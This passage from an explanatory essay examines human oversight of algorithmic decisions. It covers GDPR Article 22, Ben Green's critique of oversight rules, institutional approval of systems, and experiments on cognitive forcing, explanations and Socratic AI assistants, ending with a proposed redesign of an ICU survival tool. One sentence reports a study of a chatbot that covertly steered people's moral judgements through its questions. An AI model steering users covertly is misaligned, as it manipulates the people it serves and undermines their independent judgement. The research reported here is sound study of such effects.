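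The same reasoning might apply to a survival estimate that doctors nearly always follow, but the ruling was about credit, and courts would have to decide how much reliance counts as strong. Frequent agreement with recommendations is poor evidence of reliance, since the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial usually made the recommended decision even without seeing the recommendation.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop these changes. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position, according to The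 Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In November, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the package as a proposal.

### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on loans and bail with Chen, is the best-known critic of such rules. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably.

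Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because judges and caseworkers already make the final decision in those cases. Such restrictions may also encourage agencies to add someone who approves everything. Green wrote before the SCHUFA ruling, which weakens the argument for cases where officials rely heavily on a score.

Letting people overrule a system helps only if they use that discretion well. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges have often departed from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favoured release.

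The documents that call for "meaningful" involvement do not define it precisely, but Green finds three common elements: reviewers should have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the system. He replies that people with authority to disagree often do so in the wrong cases, that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

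Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. This is part of why human oversight is difficult, since judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion". An agency can take credit for the software's successes and blame staff for its failures. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective was in something like a moral crumple zone,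 though Green accepts that the detective could have investigated more carefully.

Green finds a similar problem in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a risk score used in sentencing. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green objects that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. This is a good objection to the court's defence of Loomis's sentence, but it is less convincing against the general idea that a score should inform a decision, because a judge can treat the score as one reason among several, which will change the sentence in some cases and not others.

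### Approving the system before anyone uses it

Green would keep people involved in these decisions and proposes "institutional oversight", which would require a government agency to justify a system before using it.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the software was. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green judges trustworthiness by rigorous tests, transparency and the stakes.

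| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also show that the combination works. Researchers would first test it on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on professionals in a laboratory. The agency would keep monitoring afterwards, for instance by checking whether staff override the system more often for one racial group.

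In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject the system. Green uses a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model. It requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

This approach suits the survival tool because the most important choice, what "survival" measures, comes long before any doctor sees a patient. A council or hospital board could debate that choice openly, while a doctor on duty can only work around it. But someone has to decide how much discretion a decision needs, and a hospital that wants to automate the decision about the bed could adopt a fixed rule and declare that little discretion remains. Councillors may also approve a long technical report without understanding it, which would give the system the same false legitimacy that Green fears from human reviewers.

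### What human review still catches

Human review catches some errors, as Green acknowledges about the child-maltreatment hotline. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the Wisconsin judge also did better than the formula would have, so removing the judge because oversight is imperfect would have led to worse decisions.

The useful question is whether reviewers correct more errors than they add. For a yes-or-no prediction, let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review improves accuracy only if:

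*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*

The invented doctor judged 100 past patients. The tool was wrong about 20 of them, and she corrected 3 of those errors (*c* = 15%). It was right about the other 80, and she wrongly overrode it for 4 of them (*f* = 5%). Her review therefore reduced the number of correct predictions from 80 to 79.

To correct more errors than she adds, a reviewer of a tool that is wrong 20% of the time has to be more than four times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely. This illustrates Green's point about difficulty, since a better tool needs a more discerning reviewer. But the calculation counts all mistakes equally. If a reviewer catches three errors and adds four, her review is still well worth having if one of the three would have killed someone and the four were harmless.

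### Making people think first

Designers can try to make reviewers more discerning, most simply by having them record their own judgement before they see any advice. This stops the advice from shaping their first impression and gives them a judgement to compare it with.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays. The radiologists either saw the AI's findings from the start or recorded a provisional answer before seeing them. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower. It seems to have made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad, which is an improvement only if the advice is bad or people were following it too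 much.

In moral experiments, people who answered first were still influenced. Participants in the study by Teng and colleagues rated each act before the chatbot talked to them, and their ratings changed afterwards. Because every participant answered first, the study cannot show whether the chatbot would have changed their ratings more if they had not.

Recording a judgement is one example of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that make people think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs in an experiment where 199 people chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation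 immediately.

However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the least help. A hospital that lets its staff choose the design they like best could therefore end up with the one that reduces over-reliance least.

It also matters which choice an institution makes more effortful. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, requires written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override its child-welfare algorithm. Green lists this among the practices that researchers should evaluate. The requirement makes staff think before they reject a recommendation but leaves accepting one easy, so it could well increase over-reliance. A fairer rule would require a sentence of justification whether staff accept or reject the recommendation.

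### Showing reasons and values

A system can also show the evidence for and against each option without recommending one, so that people have to weigh the evidence themselves. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards the New XAI*, using tasks with correct answers. Participants who saw only the evidence were more accurate and relied less on the AI than those who received a recommendation, though they also rejected slightly more good advice.

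In moral decisions, this remedy does not make the system neutral, because the developer still chooses which reasons appear. On a factual task, people can eventually judge that choice by its results. But if a screen lists three reasons to admit the woman and one to admit the man, no later result will show whether the selection was fair.

Designers can add the system's reasons to its recommendations in the hope that users will notice when the reasons are bad, but the results are disappointing. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another study he cites, people who could see a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found no clear benefit from explanations either, and in the moral experiments by Krügel and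 colleagues, the arguments hardly mattered.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), an AI explained how its choice differed from the one a person would probably make. Among 628 participants, this improved people's ability to decide without the AI, compared with ordinary explanations, and did not make their decisions with it less accurate. The result is encouraging for efforts to prevent deskilling, but the task had correct answers, so the AI could identify a likely misconception. If a doctor prefers a lottery to the system's ranking, explaining why she differs from it would treat a moral disagreement as a mistake.

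Disclosing the values built into a system most directly addresses the problem with the survival tool. A label might read "chance of leaving hospital alive, not long-term survival; chosen by the developer". Adding it takes almost no effort, and it lets doctors question a choice they might not otherwise know about.

In the closest test, which was on moral decisions, people followed the algorithm modelled on convicted criminals even though Krügel and colleagues had told them what it imitated. They did not learn which principle it applied, though, and a label stating exactly what a number leaves out may be easier to act on. The risk is that the developer treats the label as passing responsibility to the user. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin court ordered that a list of concerns accompany the risk score. Green objects that the court was telling judges both to value the score and to distrust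 it.

### Asking questions

Researchers have also tested parts of the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some received no help, some read an AI's explanation of whether the reasoning was valid, and some received the same information as a question. The question group was best at spotting flawed reasoning. This task is closer to moral deliberation than tasks involving X-rays or recipes, because a person who wants to decide well has to notice bad arguments for conclusions they like. But the task still had correct answers, and the AI was always right. If an AI based its question on a mistake, people might convince themselves that the mistake was true.

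The experiments on moral questions offer less support. Zhang and colleagues built an assistant to argue against users, but it did not clearly improve their reasoning. Teng and colleagues tested a chatbot that covertly steered people through its questions.

A Socratic assistant's questions also take time. Five minutes of dialogue is reasonable for someone deciding whether to report a colleague, but may be too long for a doctor with two patients who cannot wait. A hospital might benefit more from using the assistant for training, or when its ethics committee is choosing a triage rule.

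### Redesigning the survival tool

For the intensive-care unit, the factual trials give most support to making the doctor think first and to showing evidence without a recommendation. Disclosure has less behind it, but it is cheap and addresses the tool's main fault. A hospital could combine them as follows:

1. Before buying the tool, the hospital's ethics committee decides in public which measures it should display, and records who disagreed and why.
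2. Before any percentages appear, the doctor enters a provisional choice and the aim behind it, such as "the bed should go where it helps most".
3. The screen then shows all four measures from the original comparison, labelled in plain words, with the patients in random order and no recommendation.
4. Beside each estimate, the screen lists which test results the tool used and which it ignored, and how often similar estimates have been wrong.
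5. The doctor makes a final choice and gives one sentence of justification, whichever patient she admits.

In the second step, the doctor writes down her aim as well as her choice, because a choice alone would give her little to check the figures against. If she has written that the bed should go where it helps most, she is more likely to notice that the chances of survival with the bed don't measure this, and to look for the row that shows how much the bed improves each patient's chances. The fourth step is for errors like the one in the man's estimate, which did not take an alarming test result into account. No trial has tested this combination, and the doctor might stick to whatever she typed first, as the radiologists seem to have done.

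The hospital should therefore test the new screen on past cases before using it on patients. Suppose doctors with the old screen correct 15% of the tool's errors and override 5% of its correct predictions, while doctors with the new one correct 40% and override 8%. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time, doctors with the old screen get one fewer answer right per 100 patients than the tool alone (3 gained and 4 lost), while those with the new screen get 1.6 more right (8 gained and 6.4 lost). If the tool is wrong only 10% of the time, even doctors with the new screen do worse than the tool alone (4 gained and 7.2 lost).

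Those figures cover only the prediction. To assess the choice between the patients, the hospital could check whether doctors can say what each percentage measures, whether they mention a reason for choosing the other patient, and whether their final choices fit the aims they wrote down. A doctor who wrote "where it helps most" as her aim and then admitted the man because of his 70% would fail the last check, unless she could explain why she changed her mind.
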